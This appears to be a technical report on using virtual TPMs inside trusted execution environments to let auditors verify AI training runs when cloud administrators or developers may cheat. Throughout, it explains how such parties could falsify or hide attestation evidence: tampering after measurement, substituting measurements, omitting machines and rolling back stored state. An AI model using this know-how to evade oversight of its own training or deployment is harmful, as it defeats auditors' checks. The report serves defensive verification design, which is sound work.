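# Whether a virtual TPM can attest an AI training run when the cloud administrator is the adversary

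## What would an auditor ask a virtual TPM to prove?

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores cryptographic keys, records measurements of the software a computer loads, and signs reports of those measurements. Each measurement is a hash, which is a short, fixed-length number computed from code, data or settings. Changing a single bit of the input changes the hash. A remote auditor who knows the expected hash can compare it with the signed one to check whether the machine loaded the right software.

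Cloud companies run many virtual machines on each physical server, and a single TPM chip serves them poorly. Wang, Cheng and colleagues point out in *SvTPM* (2019) that the chip has slow input and output, little permanent memory and few registers for measurements. Google, VMware and Microsoft have instead adopted the virtual TPM (vTPM), software that gives a virtual machine the functions of a TPM.

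The same kind of signed record could help an outsider check how a company trained an AI model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses what regulators and auditors might want to verify. This includes how much computation a run used, whether a group of chips was training an AI model and, if so, at what stage of the model's life. The most demanding checks concern the content of the run, such as whether the training data included material relevant to building weapons, or whether the developer carried out certain safety evaluations. Developers want to keep their code, data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) secret, and a signed record might answer some of these questions without opening the model to inspection.

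A virtual TPM is a program on a computer that someone else runs. On an ordinary cloud server, the administrator can read its memory and replace its files. Some designs therefore place it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. How far an auditor could then rely on the virtual TPM's record depends on who wants to falsify it and which facts it has to establish.

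### The parties and the three cases

The developer rents machines and trains a model on them. The cloud administrator runs the machines' disks, network and hypervisor (the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines). The auditor works for a regulator, a treaty partner or a customer, and sees only what the others send. The chip vendor, such as AMD or Intel, makes the processor and holds the keys that identify genuine chips.

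In the *honest-developer case*, the administrator works against a developer who wants the record to be true. Wang and colleagues designed their system for this situation, in which a malicious administrator or a compromised hypervisor tries to obtain a tenant's keys and data. *SoK*, a 2025 review of confidential cloud services by Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, similarly assumes that the attacker has full control of the hypervisor and the host operating system. The developer can help the auditor by choosing the software inside the virtual machine, withholding data from a machine that fails a check, and keeping its own records.

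In the *collusion case*, the developer and the administrator both want the auditor to believe something false, for example that a run used half as much computation as it did. They can combine the developer's access inside the virtual machine with the administrator's access outside it, and neither will report the other.

In the *in-house case*, the cloud company is also the developer. Google and Microsoft, for example, both sell cloud computing and train large models. Such a company has all the access of two colluding firms without needing another firm's cooperation. The auditor also loses a cross-check, because no second company holds a contract or an invoice that the auditor could compare with the record.

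Published systems often assume an adversary other than the cloud administrator, so their guarantees may not carry over. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) propose running safety benchmarks inside TEEs when the model provider and the auditor do not trust each other. Both sides load their material (models, audit code, test data) into the TEE, which signs the results for a public registry. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype platform that issues signed records of training, assumes that the platform is trustworthy. It accepts only pre-approved training workflows and blocks remote shells, because a user who could run arbitrary code could falsify the record. TEEs are left to future versions. These restrictions offer little protection against a dishonest platform operator, who controls the pipeline that produces the evidence.

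### How a TPM records and signs

For an auditor, the central part of a TPM is its set of platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, an operation that TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the Trusted Computing Group's specification for TPMs, defines in one line:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. After two measurements, m1 and m2, the register holds H(H(start || m1) || m2), so the second hash depends on the first measurement.

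In a toy version, every value is a two-digit number and H is the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The training script's measurement is 41 and the settings file's is 58. Extending the register with 41 means hashing 0041, which leaves 41. Extending it with 58 means hashing 4158, which leaves 84.

| Measurements, in order | Register after the first | Register after the second |
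|---|---|---|
| 41 (script), 58 (settings) | 41 | 84 |
| 58 (settings), 41 (script) | 58 | 21 |
| 42 (altered script), 58 (settings) | 42 | 87 |

Swapping the order changes the result, and so does altering the script. The toy hash is easy to defeat, though, because a cheat whose altered script had the measurement 42 could pick a settings file with the measurement 55 and get 84 again. A real TPM uses a function such as SHA-256, whose outputs are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute file that would reproduce the original result.

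A PCR can combine any number of measurements into one value, but it does not list them. The software that takes the measurements keeps a separate log, and a verifier replays the log through the formula to check that it produces the same value. The log can be stored on an untrusted disk because any edit would change the result. Replaying the log cannot reveal an event that nobody measured, because the event is missing from both the log and the PCR.

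A PCR changes only when it is extended or reset. Restarting the TPM returns the registers to their starting values, and platform rules allow software to reset some of them at other times. Anyone who can reset a TPM without restarting the machine it measures can start a new record of measurements, which is one reason to keep a virtual TPM outside the administrator's control.

The TPM reports its registers in a *quote*, a signed statement that covers the selected PCR values and a fresh number, or nonce, from the verifier. In TPM 2.0, the current standard, the quote contains only a hash of the PCR values, so the verifier has to obtain the values separately and recompute the hash. The check fails if a register changes in between. TCG suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or repeating the quote until it matches the values read. A training job that extended a PCR every few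 seconds would have to allow for these mismatches.

Trust in the signature depends on two keys. The *endorsement key* identifies the TPM. The *attestation key* signs the quotes, and the TPM will not use it to sign outside data that imitates a quote. An auditor still needs a reason to believe that the attestation key is held in a genuine TPM. To provide one, a certificate authority can encrypt a challenge that only the TPM with the right endorsement key can decrypt. The TPM releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key in question, and the authority then certifies that key.

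The chain depends on the endorsement key, which is where a virtual TPM differs most from a chip. A manufacturer can certify a chip's endorsement key at the factory, but a virtual TPM generates its key later, in software. According to TCG's specification, an endorsement key without a certificate from a trusted entity should be trusted no more than any key made in software. Wang and colleagues treat this as one of the main problems in building a secure virtual TPM and solve it by having the processor attest to the key. If the cloud company issued the certificate on its own authority, a developer training on its own cloud would be vouching for itself.

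A TPM can also restrict access to secrets by *sealing* them, which means encrypting them so that only a particular TPM or TEE, in an approved state, can decrypt them. A developer might seal the key to its training data so that an altered virtual machine could not open the data. This protects the data from the administrator when the developer is honest, but adds little when the developer colludes, because the developer already has the data and can hand it over another way.

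A TPM must keep these keys when the power is off. A chip stores them in its own non-volatile memory (NVRAM), while a virtual TPM stores them, along with its seeds and PCR values, in an *NVRAM file* on the host's disk. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, providers often encrypt this file, but encryption alone does not protect it against tampering or against rollback, in which someone restores an old state as if it were current.

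### What the processor adds

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a proposal for verifiable private training, defines a TEE as a hardware-backed isolated environment that keeps code and data confidential and intact even if the host operating system or hypervisor is compromised. Early TEEs protected single programs. A *confidential VM* protects a whole virtual machine, so it suits a training job that needs an ordinary operating system.

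*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds and detects attempts to swap, replay or remap that memory. The administrator can still pause the machine, deny it resources or switch it off, because the design does not guarantee availability.

A security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine while building it. As with a PCR, it adds each memory page's content, address and type to a running hash, so the same pages in a different order give a different result. The security processor then signs an *attestation report* with a key certified by AMD. The report contains this launch measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes supplied by the virtual machine, such as a verifier's nonce or the hash of a longer document.

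The launch measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the initial file system and the start-up settings. It does not cover disks mounted later, code downloaded later or changes made while the machine runs, so it misses most datasets, training scripts and saved checkpoints. Intel's counterpart, TDX, has four registers that software can extend with new measurements after launch. A virtual TPM does the same with more registers and in a format that existing tools already read. This is the main reason to want one inside a confidential VM, where the processor already signs its own reports.

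Neither kind of report establishes the quality of the code. Attestation, Asad and colleagues write, "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", so a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor still receives an accurate measurement. They also trust the cloud company more than the phrase "the cloud provider is untrusted" suggests. They distrust it as operator of the hypervisor but trust it not to physically attack the running chips in its data center. An auditor who regards the administrator as the adversary may not want to extend that trust.

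Most widely available TEEs protect the central processor, but most of the arithmetic in AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* keeps the model state and the checking logic inside the TEE, sends the heavy computation to an untrusted GPU and recomputes a random sample of the results. A virtual TPM in a confidential VM would likewise be separate from the GPUs doing most of the computation it is meant to attest.

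### Who checks the evidence

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the standard terms. An *attester* produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* compares the evidence with expected values, called reference values, and issues a result. A *relying party* uses the result to make a decision. An *endorser*, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected values.

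In an audit of a training run, the confidential VM with its virtual TPM is the attester, the chip vendor is the endorser, and the auditor is the relying party. The auditor should also run the verifier. It is less obvious who should supply the reference values. An auditor learns nothing useful from the hash of a training script unless they have seen the script or know someone who has reviewed it. If the developer supplies both the script and the expected hash, a match shows that the run loaded that script, but not what the script does.

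The architecture lets one entity hold several roles. In the in-house case, the cloud company could run the attester, operate the verifier and publish the reference values. An auditor who accepted that arrangement would rely on the company for everything except the chip vendor's endorsement. The route the evidence takes also affects whom the auditor must trust. In the standard's passport model, the attester collects a result from a verifier and shows it to any number of relying parties. A developer could satisfy regulators in several countries with one result, but those regulators would all depend on the verifier and might never see the underlying evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts.

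Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish the environment that takes measurements from the environment being measured, and they use the TPM to show why this matters. Another component has to collect the values and send them to the TPM, so the measuring environment is the TPM together with that component. Usually the components form a chain in which firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel may measure an application. A PCR value for a training script is only as trustworthy as the kernel that submitted it, so the auditor has to check the kernel, the bootloader, and the firmware too.

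In the honest-developer case, the tenant's software gives the virtual TPM accurate measurements, and the task is to keep the administrator from interfering. In the other two cases, the party under audit may have written the software that supplies the measurements. Shielding the virtual TPM from the administrator does not prevent that software from supplying false ones. The auditor would need to have approved the measuring software beforehand and to confirm from the launch measurement that the approved version started.

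### What counts as the configuration of a training run

"Configuration" could mean almost anything about a run, so a fixed list of claims is useful. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of training claim that a developer can record and attach to a model.

| Kind of claim | What it records |
|---|---|
| Data | Dataset identifiers, versions or hashes, and the rules for sampling from them |
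| Code | Training scripts, configuration files and the exact versions in the code repository |
| Environment | Software dependencies, the base image of the container, versions of critical libraries |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, as a hash |
| Compute context | Type of accelerator, driver and toolchain versions, as a hash |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, hashes of the output files |

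In their scheme, the issuer signs each claim and ties it to the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can attach the claims to a different model without being detected. The scheme is meant to protect companies that download models from others against a forged or missing history. This is a position paper whose evaluation is planned but not yet done. The signature shows who made a claim and which file it concerns, but not whether the claim was true when the developer signed it. A virtual TPM would help with this if it could tie some of the six claims to what a machine actually loaded.

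The list includes hyperparameters and compute context as hashes, which commit the developer to the values without revealing them. An auditor can check those values only if the developer later discloses them. The list also includes the type of accelerator and the start and end times, but not the number of chips or operations. Without those numbers, a regulator cannot tell from the record whether a training run used enough compute to trigger rules that apply above a threshold, as some rules under the EU's AI Act do.

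### Confidentiality, integrity, freshness and completeness

Even for a single claim, "reliable evidence" can mean four different things, and a system may deliver one of them without the others.

*Confidentiality* means that only those entitled to a secret can learn it. The secrets here are the developer's material and the virtual TPM's signing key. If the developer is honest, the administrator must learn neither. If the two collude, the developer's material hardly needs hiding from the administrator, but the signing key must stay hidden from both, because anyone with a copy can sign whatever register values they like. This requirement is stricter than a cloud customer's usual one, because a customer normally expects to control its own virtual TPM. *RFC 9334* recognizes the need for it, noting that in many cases the owner of an attesting device must not be able to extract its keys.

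*Integrity* means nobody has altered the evidence or the process that produced it. The hash chain and the signature protect the evidence after it enters the TPM. Before then, integrity depends on the measuring software and on the TEE that keeps the administrator from changing that software in memory.

*Freshness* means that the evidence describes the present state, or the state at a known time. Verifiers commonly check it with a nonce: they send an unpredictable number, and its appearance in the signed quote shows that the TPM signed after they sent it. The nonce dates only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older, for example if a machine recorded them at start-up and stored them until it could reach the verifier. In a training run of several weeks, a quote signed on the last day may contain a measurement from the first. Timestamps could date each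 claim separately, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the host, which the administrator controls. A third method uses an outside service that periodically issues a new identifier to both sides, so the attester needs no clock, but this adds another party to trust. Dating a signature doesn't reveal whether someone restored the virtual TPM to an earlier state before it signed.

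*Completeness* means that the evidence covers everything it should. A TPM is designed to give an accurate digest of the measurements software sends it, and a virtual TPM receives measurements from one virtual machine. O'Gara and colleagues call the resulting risk selective reporting. An auditor who doesn't know which devices belonged to a training cluster cannot tell whether the developer has concealed part of the run. They add that a developer could split the work among several data centers or cloud companies, so that no single set of records shows the total.

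An auditor can't easily tell why a quote is missing. The administrator can stop a confidential VM at any moment, so the cause may be a crash, sabotage of an honest developer, or a developer hiding what it ran during that time. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 virtual machines and submits quotes from 900 of them. Even if every signature is valid, every log matches its registers and every nonce is new, the 900 quotes contain no evidence of the other 100 machines. To find them, the auditor needs a list of chips from another source and a way to compare their total capacity with the work the company declared.

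## How does a trusted execution environment shield a virtual TPM?

A virtual TPM normally runs on the host, outside the virtual machine it serves. In a common open-source setup, the virtual machine sends its TPM commands to QEMU, the program that emulates its devices, and QEMU passes them to a software TPM running as an ordinary process on the same server. An administrator with full privileges can copy the private attestation key from that process's memory and sign a convincing record of a training run that never took place.

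Switching to a confidential VM does not solve the problem if the vTPM stays on the host, because the processor keeps the administrator out of the virtual machine's memory but not the vTPM's. In *Secure vTPMs for confidential VMs* (2022), developers on a Linux mailing list wrote that, as far as they knew, existing vTPMs were insecure in this setting.

Wang and colleagues describe three earlier ways of protecting a vTPM. One uses the server's physical TPM to encrypt the vTPM's state file, which protects the keys on disk but not in memory while the vTPM runs. Another gives each vTPM its own small virtual machine, but a cloud administrator can still access the keys there. The third runs the vTPM in System Management Mode, a privileged processor mode that isolates it strongly but suspends all the other processor cores each time the vTPM runs.

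Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Remote attestation of confidential VMs using ephemeral vTPMs* (2023), set out what a better design needs. Neither the host nor the guest (the software inside the virtual machine, including its operating system) should be able to access the vTPM's internals. Nobody should be able to alter commands and replies in transit. The client, not the provider, should control the vTPM's stored state. Keeping the guest out matters to an auditor because a colluding developer controls the guest's operating system.

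### SvTPM: one enclave per virtual machine

SvTPM, designed by Wang and colleagues, uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older kind of TEE that shields part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. Intel calls the shielded part an *enclave*.

When QEMU starts a virtual machine, it creates an enclave for that machine's vTPM and loads Libtpms, an open-source library that implements the TPM 2.0 commands. The enclave checks the library's hash before running it and lasts until the virtual machine shuts down or restarts. SGX offered only 128 MB of protected memory, so Wang and colleagues kept the enclave small. It holds the library, the cryptographic code, the vTPM's state and four added modules that handle stored state, identity, rollback and the clock. QEMU's interface to the vTPM and the virtual machine's BIOS stay outside the enclave.

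The driver in the virtual machine passes each command to QEMU, which calls the enclave. The enclave executes the command and returns the result by the same route. The private keys stay in the enclave, but the commands and results pass through software that the enclave does not protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tamper with a result after it leaves the enclave. They propose an encrypted channel, such as SSL, between the enclave and the virtual machine, and warn that it may slow the vTPM down.

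The vTPM signs its quotes, so an auditor can detect one that was altered on its way out, but measurements on their way in have no such protection. If software along the way replaces the hash of one training script with that of another, the vTPM extends its register with the wrong value and later signs the result with a genuine key. The auditor cannot detect the substitution from the quote.

### An Intel signature in place of a factory certificate

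SvTPM's endorsement key has no factory certificate, so Wang and colleagues require the vTPM to be running on real SGX hardware and its enclave to have the expected measurement before the key is accepted.

To prove that its endorsement key belongs to approved code running on a genuine Intel processor, the enclave hashes the public key and requests a signature over the hash and the enclave's own measurement. A separate *quoting enclave* on the same machine signs them using Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's scheme for signing on behalf of genuine processors. A certificate authority checks the signature with the online Intel Attestation Service. If the signature is valid and the measurement is the approved one, the authority issues a certificate for the vTPM's attestation key. A verifier can then treat the vTPM's quotes like those of a hardware TPM.

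The chain works because one signature covers both the enclave's measurement and the hash of the key. If the signature covered only the measurement, a cheat could take it from a genuine SvTPM enclave and present it with a key made on a laptop. A signed key hash without the measurement would not show what software held the private key. A signature over both shows the auditor that the approved code, running in an enclave, supplied the hash of this particular key.

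The auditor has to trust Intel's processor, the quoting enclave, the attestation service and the certificate authority. If the cloud company runs the certificate authority, the auditor should ask for the SGX signature itself instead of relying on the certificate. Narayanan and colleagues note that past SGX vulnerabilities allowed attackers to extract the quoting enclave's attestation keys and forge reports. Someone with such a key could obtain a certificate for a vTPM running outside an enclave.

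The chain also makes SvTPM depend on Intel's online service, which the certificate authority needs to check a new enclave. Published descriptions differ on this point. The 2019 paper specifies EPID and the online service, while Narayanan and colleagues describe SvTPM as relying on Intel's Data Center Attestation Primitives, a different way of attesting SGX enclaves. An auditor would need to know which method an installation used before deciding whose signatures and services to rely on.

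### What SvTPM assumes about the hypervisor

In SvTPM, Wang and colleagues assume an adversary with superuser access to the system and physical access to the hardware, and they trust only the processor and the code in the enclave. They leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. They also make an exception for the hypervisor, which they assume is "benign-but-vulnerable", meaning that it may have bugs an attacker can exploit, but whoever runs it is not trying to cheat. They make this exception because the hypervisor creates, stops and destroys virtual machines and their vTPMs, and they do not think a real cloud could work if nobody trusted it to do so.

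SvTPM assumes that the hypervisor is benign but vulnerable. It is realistic to assume vulnerabilities, since Narayanan and colleagues count 428 published over a decade in the hypervisor Xen, 111 in KVM and 154 in VMware's. But an auditor cannot assume the hypervisor is benign when the administrator is the adversary. That assumption also fits awkwardly with the rest of the threat model, which treats the host operating system as untrusted. SvTPM runs on KVM, which turns the host's Linux kernel into the hypervisor, so an administrator who can replace the operating system can also replace the hypervisor.

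If the hypervisor is hostile, the enclave still protects the private keys, so the administrator cannot copy them and sign quotes elsewhere. However, SvTPM shields only the vTPM, and the training job runs in an ordinary virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor can read and change. The administrator could let the approved training software load, wait for the vTPM to record it, and then alter the software in memory, and the register would still hold the expected value.

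The proposed SSL channel would not help much either, because the virtual machine's end of the channel keeps its secrets in that same exposed memory. A hostile hypervisor could impersonate the virtual machine and send the enclave any measurements. SvTPM includes a check that the right vTPM is serving the right virtual machine, but the cloud platform, which is the party under suspicion, makes the comparison. The auditor would therefore receive a genuine signature over values that the administrator could have chosen.

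Shielding only the vTPM gives much less protection than the phrase "vTPM in an enclave" suggests. It still helps in the honest-developer case against a narrower threat, such as an employee who can copy files and inspect processes but cannot change the hypervisor. To withstand a hostile hypervisor, a design must also protect the virtual machine and the path between it and the vTPM.

### SVSM-vTPM: a vTPM inside the confidential VM

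Narayanan and colleagues built their vTPM on AMD SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and can divide that memory among four privilege levels. Software at level 0, the highest, can protect its memory from software at the other levels. AMD has published a specification for a small piece of firmware, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), that runs at level 0 and provides services to the operating system below it. Narayanan and colleagues put the vTPM in this module and call the result SVSM-vTPM. The virtual machine's ordinary firmware, kernel and applications run at level 1.

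Memory encryption and privilege levels prevent the host and the guest, respectively, from accessing the vTPM's memory. Even someone with complete control of the kernel at level 1 can only send commands to the vTPM. They can request a quote but cannot read the attestation key or set a register to a chosen value. This meets the requirement that the signing key stay hidden from both the administrator and the developer.

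Commands and replies no longer travel through QEMU. The kernel writes a command to a page of the virtual machine's own encrypted memory and then triggers a switch to level 0. The switch passes through the hypervisor, which cannot read or change the message. The hypervisor can either resume the virtual machine at the level the guest asked for or refuse to resume it, which halts the entire virtual machine. A hostile administrator therefore cannot drop one measurement and let the training continue.

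At start-up, AMD's security processor measures the files that make up the initial virtual machine, including the service module and the vTPM code. The service module starts first, sets up its memory and creates a vTPM with a new endorsement key. The vTPM makes new keys at every boot and saves nothing to the host's disk, which is why Narayanan and colleagues call it *ephemeral*.

A vTPM needs good random numbers to create keys, but a virtual machine that has just started has few sources of randomness that the host does not control. The vTPM therefore uses processor instructions whose output the host cannot influence in a confidential VM. A bug in some AMD processors once made one of these instructions return a constant instead of a random number. Such a fault might let an attacker guess the vTPM's starting values, recreate its attestation key and forge quotes. Narayanan and colleagues suggest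 mixing in a second source, such as the hash of a key that the security processor derives.

### Genuine hardware, unaltered code and an authentic key

Like SvTPM, this vTPM has no manufacturer's certificate. Narayanan and colleagues use a single AMD attestation report instead, and a verifier has to establish three things from it.

The vTPM must run in a confidential VM on genuine AMD hardware. The verifier checks this by verifying the report's signature, which only an AMD security processor can produce.

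The vTPM's code must be unaltered. To check this, the verifier compares the launch measurement in the attestation report with the expected value. The measurement covers the service module, the vTPM and anything else that starts at level 0. Since the implementation is open source, an auditor could build the module from reviewed code and compute the expected value without asking the cloud company.

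The endorsement key must belong to this vTPM. Before requesting the report, the vTPM hashes its public endorsement key and puts the digest in the 64-byte field that AMD leaves for the virtual machine's own data. KVM Forum's *Zero-trust vTPM for confidential VMs* (2023), a conference presentation of the design, specifies SHA-512, whose output fills the field exactly. The security processor signs the report with the digest inside, and the vTPM stores the signed report where a chip would keep its endorsement certificate.

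A digest alone would not be enough, because software at any privilege level can request an attestation report. A malicious kernel could create a fake vTPM and obtain a genuine AMD signature over the fake key's digest. The report therefore also includes the privilege level of the software that requested it, and the processor prevents software at level 1 from claiming level 0. The verifier must reject any report that does not give level 0.

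The level proves little unless the auditor also checks the launch measurement. A cloud provider could start the virtual machine without the service module. The guest's whole operating system would then run at level 0 and could request reports that pass the level check. The launch measurement would differ, however, because it would not include the service module. An auditor who checked only the AMD signature and the level would accept a key that the developer's own kernel controlled.

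Narayanan and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with Keylime, an open-source system for attesting large numbers of machines. Keylime has an *agent* on each machine, a *registrar* that admits new machines, and a *verifier* that checks them afterwards. With an ordinary TPM, the agent sends the registrar the public endorsement key, the public attestation key and the manufacturer's certificate. In the demonstration, it sends the AMD report instead of the certificate. The registrar validates the report and compares the digest in it with the endorsement key. It rejects a genuine report from another virtual machine, or from an earlier boot of the same one, because that report contains the digest of a different key.

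The registrar then uses an encrypted challenge to confirm that the same TPM holds the attestation key. From then on, the verifier requests quotes, and the agent returns each one with a log of the boot sequence and a log from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures programs and kernel extensions before they run. The verifier runs the usual checks on the quote and the logs, then compares the log entries with a list of approved values.

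Only the check on the endorsement key had to change, so existing attestation software can work with the new vTPM almost unmodified. In an audit, however, if the cloud company ran the registrar, the auditor's verifier would accept whichever attestation keys the company had registered and would never receive the AMD report that justified them.

### What remains to be trusted in SVSM-vTPM

Narayanan and colleagues assume the attacker has unrestricted control of the host's firmware, hypervisor and operating system, and physical access to the machine. The attacker may also exploit flaws in the guest's kernel. Their design does not depend on a "benign" hypervisor, so a hostile one affects it differently from a design that does.

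| Action by a hostile hypervisor | SvTPM | SVSM-vTPM |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the vTPM's private keys | The enclave prevents it | Encrypted memory prevents it |
| Change a measurement on its way to the vTPM | Possible | Encrypted memory prevents it |
| Change the training software after its measurement | Possible | SEV-SNP prevents it |
| Start altered vTPM code | The enclave measurement reveals it | The launch measurement reveals it |
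| Stop the virtual machine | Possible | Possible |

The entries for SVSM-vTPM hold only if AMD's hardware works as intended. Narayanan and colleagues trust the processor, the implementation of SEV-SNP and the service module. They assume the attacker has physical access but rely on memory encryption to make that access useless, and they exclude attacks that learn secrets by watching how the encrypted memory changes. Asad and colleagues, describing the same AMD technology, instead trust the cloud company not to attack running chips.

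Users must also trust the vTPM's own code. Narayanan and colleagues added about 1,500 lines to the existing service module, along with a small C library, the WolfSSL cryptographic library and Microsoft's reference implementation of TPM 2.0. They assume that WolfSSL and Microsoft's code have no bugs. They point out that Microsoft's code also runs in hardware TPMs, so a flaw in it might affect a chip too. SvTPM's prototype, by comparison, needed more than 43,000 new lines, although not all of them run inside the enclave. In 2023, SVSM-vTPM's developers were contributing their code to open-source service modules that others could inspect.

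A developer who wants to deceive the auditor could instead attack from inside the guest. IMA measures files, so it misses code injected into a running program or, through certain extension mechanisms, into the kernel. Narayanan and colleagues exclude these gaps from their threat model, which is reasonable when the guest's owner wants an accurate record, but a colluding developer could exploit them. The vTPM would limit the damage somewhat, because measurements already in its registers stay there. A kernel compromised halfway through a run could not erase the record of how it had started, but it could omit or falsify all later measurements.

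### Other ways to combine a vTPM and a TEE

*eTPM* (2018) is an earlier SGX design for Xen. Its enclaves run in Dom0, the privileged virtual machine from which Xen manages the others. A physical TPM measures the server's firmware, hypervisor and Dom0, and each enclave vTPM measures one customer's virtual machine. The physical TPM's measurements could in principle give the auditor evidence about the layer that SvTPM takes on trust, but the enclave checks them itself and passes on only the result, to keep details of the provider's platform private. The auditor would therefore not see what the server had loaded.

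The design also lets customers add their own security functions to the vTPM. This suits a company with special requirements but complicates an audit, because each customized vTPM has a different measurement and the auditor would have to review each version. Both *eTPM* and SvTPM tie the vTPM's sealed data to the customer's signing key, so that a customer can update the enclave without losing the data. A colluding developer could use that key to approve a different enclave, which might then open the sealed data and release the attestation key. *eTPM* also assumes that SGX is secure and that the provider's data center is safe from physical attack.

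*CoCoTPM* (Pecholt and Wessel, 2022) puts the vTPMs in their own confidential VM, which serves other confidential VMs on the same host. Neither the host nor its operator is trusted. Because the vTPM and the customer's VM are in separate encrypted memories, each has to identify the other. When the customer's VM starts, the vTPM service supplies a nonce and the VM creates a temporary key. The processor signs a report covering the nonce, the key and the VM's launch measurement. The service checks the report and extends a TPM register with the measurement, so the first entry in the TPM's record comes from the processor rather than from the customer's VM. The service and the VM also agree on a shared secret, which they then use to encrypt and authenticate every TPM command.

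Narayanan and colleagues object that such a central service is a single point of failure. One malicious customer could overload it, and anyone who broke into it would have the keys of every vTPM it managed. They add that CoCoTPM certifies its endorsement keys through a self-signed authority, whereas their own chain ends at AMD. They are promoting a rival design, but their first objection is fairly strong for an audit of a large training run. An attacker who broke into a central service could falsify the records of every virtual machine it served, while with SVSM-vTPM they would have to break into each one separately. The central approach has an advantage on processors without anything like AMD's privilege levels, for which Narayanan and colleagues themselves suggest a neighboring TEE.

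Another option is to keep a hardware TPM alongside the TEE and have the verifier check both. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that the usual threat model for confidential VMs overlooks which physical platform a VM is running on. The proposed protocol links the TEE's report to a TPM on the host and seals the vTPM's attestation key to measurements of the host's software, including the hypervisor. An auditor would need a link of this kind to know which machines took part in a run, and not just that some genuine processor did. However, it adds another chip whose manufacturer the auditor must trust and another set of expected measurements to maintain.

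### How much the shielding costs

Shielding a vTPM adds little delay. Wang and colleagues timed the creation of an RSA key, one of the slowest TPM operations, on a server with an Intel Xeon processor. A physical TPM took 5.17 seconds on average, an unprotected vTPM 42.44 milliseconds and SvTPM 47.19 milliseconds. The enclave added about 11 percent to the unprotected vTPM's time, but SvTPM was still about 110 times faster than the physical TPM. SvTPM was also slower than the unprotected vTPM and faster than the physical TPM when encrypting and decrypting a disk with Windows BitLocker.

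Their headline result is less reliable. The 2019 paper reports that SvTPM loads its NVRAM file 2,600 times faster than a vTPM that relies on a hardware TPM, but it lists load times of 0.015 milliseconds for SvTPM and 267 milliseconds for the other vTPM, a ratio of 17,800. The journal version by Wang and colleagues (2023) gives a ratio of 1,700. If the slower time is right, the published ratios imply that SvTPM loads the file in about 0.10 or 0.16 milliseconds. The discrepancy does not affect the design's security or the RSA figures, and a vTPM loads this file only at start-up.

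Narayanan and colleagues timed the operations that attestation uses most, repeating each one 3,000 times in each of three runs. They report the averages in microseconds.

| Operation | SVSM-vTPM | Host-run vTPM | TPM chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the registers | 3.3 | 15.4 | 30,026 |
| Extend one register | 2.4 | 4.4 | 9,359 |
| Sign a quote | 10.2 | 49.5 | 262,143 |
| Create a primary key | 8.5 | 30.4 | 192,918 |

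The shielded vTPM was about twice as fast as the host-run one at extending a register and about five times as fast at signing a quote. Commands to either vTPM pass through the hypervisor, but with the host-run version, QEMU also relays each command to a separate process.

The comparison with the chip looks wrong. The figures imply that a quote takes about 25,000 times as long on the chip, yet the paper also describes physical TPMs as only "an order of magnitude slower" than emulated ones. A mistaken unit would explain the conflict. If the figures for the two vTPMs were really in milliseconds, the chip would be about 9 times slower than SVSM-vTPM at reading registers and 26 times slower at signing a quote. Measurements by Pecholt and Wessel support this explanation. Reading 24 registers took 8 to 10 milliseconds on a host-run software TPM, and 24 and 31 milliseconds on two TPM chips.

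Pecholt and Wessel's design adds more overhead than SvTPM's because it encrypts every command and reply. With AMD SEV-SNP, creating an RSA key took 189 milliseconds, compared with 119 milliseconds for an unshielded software TPM. The two hardware TPM chips took 3.7 and 12.6 seconds.

None of these delays would hold up a training run that recorded a measurement every few seconds. Even the chip that Narayanan and colleagues tested could extend a register about 100 times a second. But if 100 virtual machines shared that chip and requested quotes at the same moment, it would take 26 seconds to serve them all. With a vTPM in each virtual machine, all 100 vTPMs could sign at once.

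## Can the administrator replace or roll back the virtual TPM's stored state?

A TEE protects a vTPM's memory but not its NVRAM file, which is stored on a disk the administrator controls. After each TPM command, SvTPM's enclave updates the state, seals it with AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also detects changes, and writes it to this file. The administrator cannot read the sealed file, and the enclave rejects it if even one bit has been altered.

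The administrator can still keep old copies of the sealed state, which decrypt with the same key as the newest one. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024), a study of blockchains that rely on TEEs, points out that an enclave gets its sealed data through the operating system and cannot distinguish the latest version from a stale one. Sealing is also weak evidence of which virtual machine the state belongs to. SGX derives the sealing key from a secret in the processor and the identity of the enclave, so two copies of the same program on the same processor get the same key. If a file decrypts correctly, an enclave with access to that key must have written it, but the auditor does not learn when, or which virtual machine the enclave was serving. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage design for confidential VMs, therefore treats freshness as a requirement separate from confidentiality and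 integrity.

### Replacement, rollback and forks

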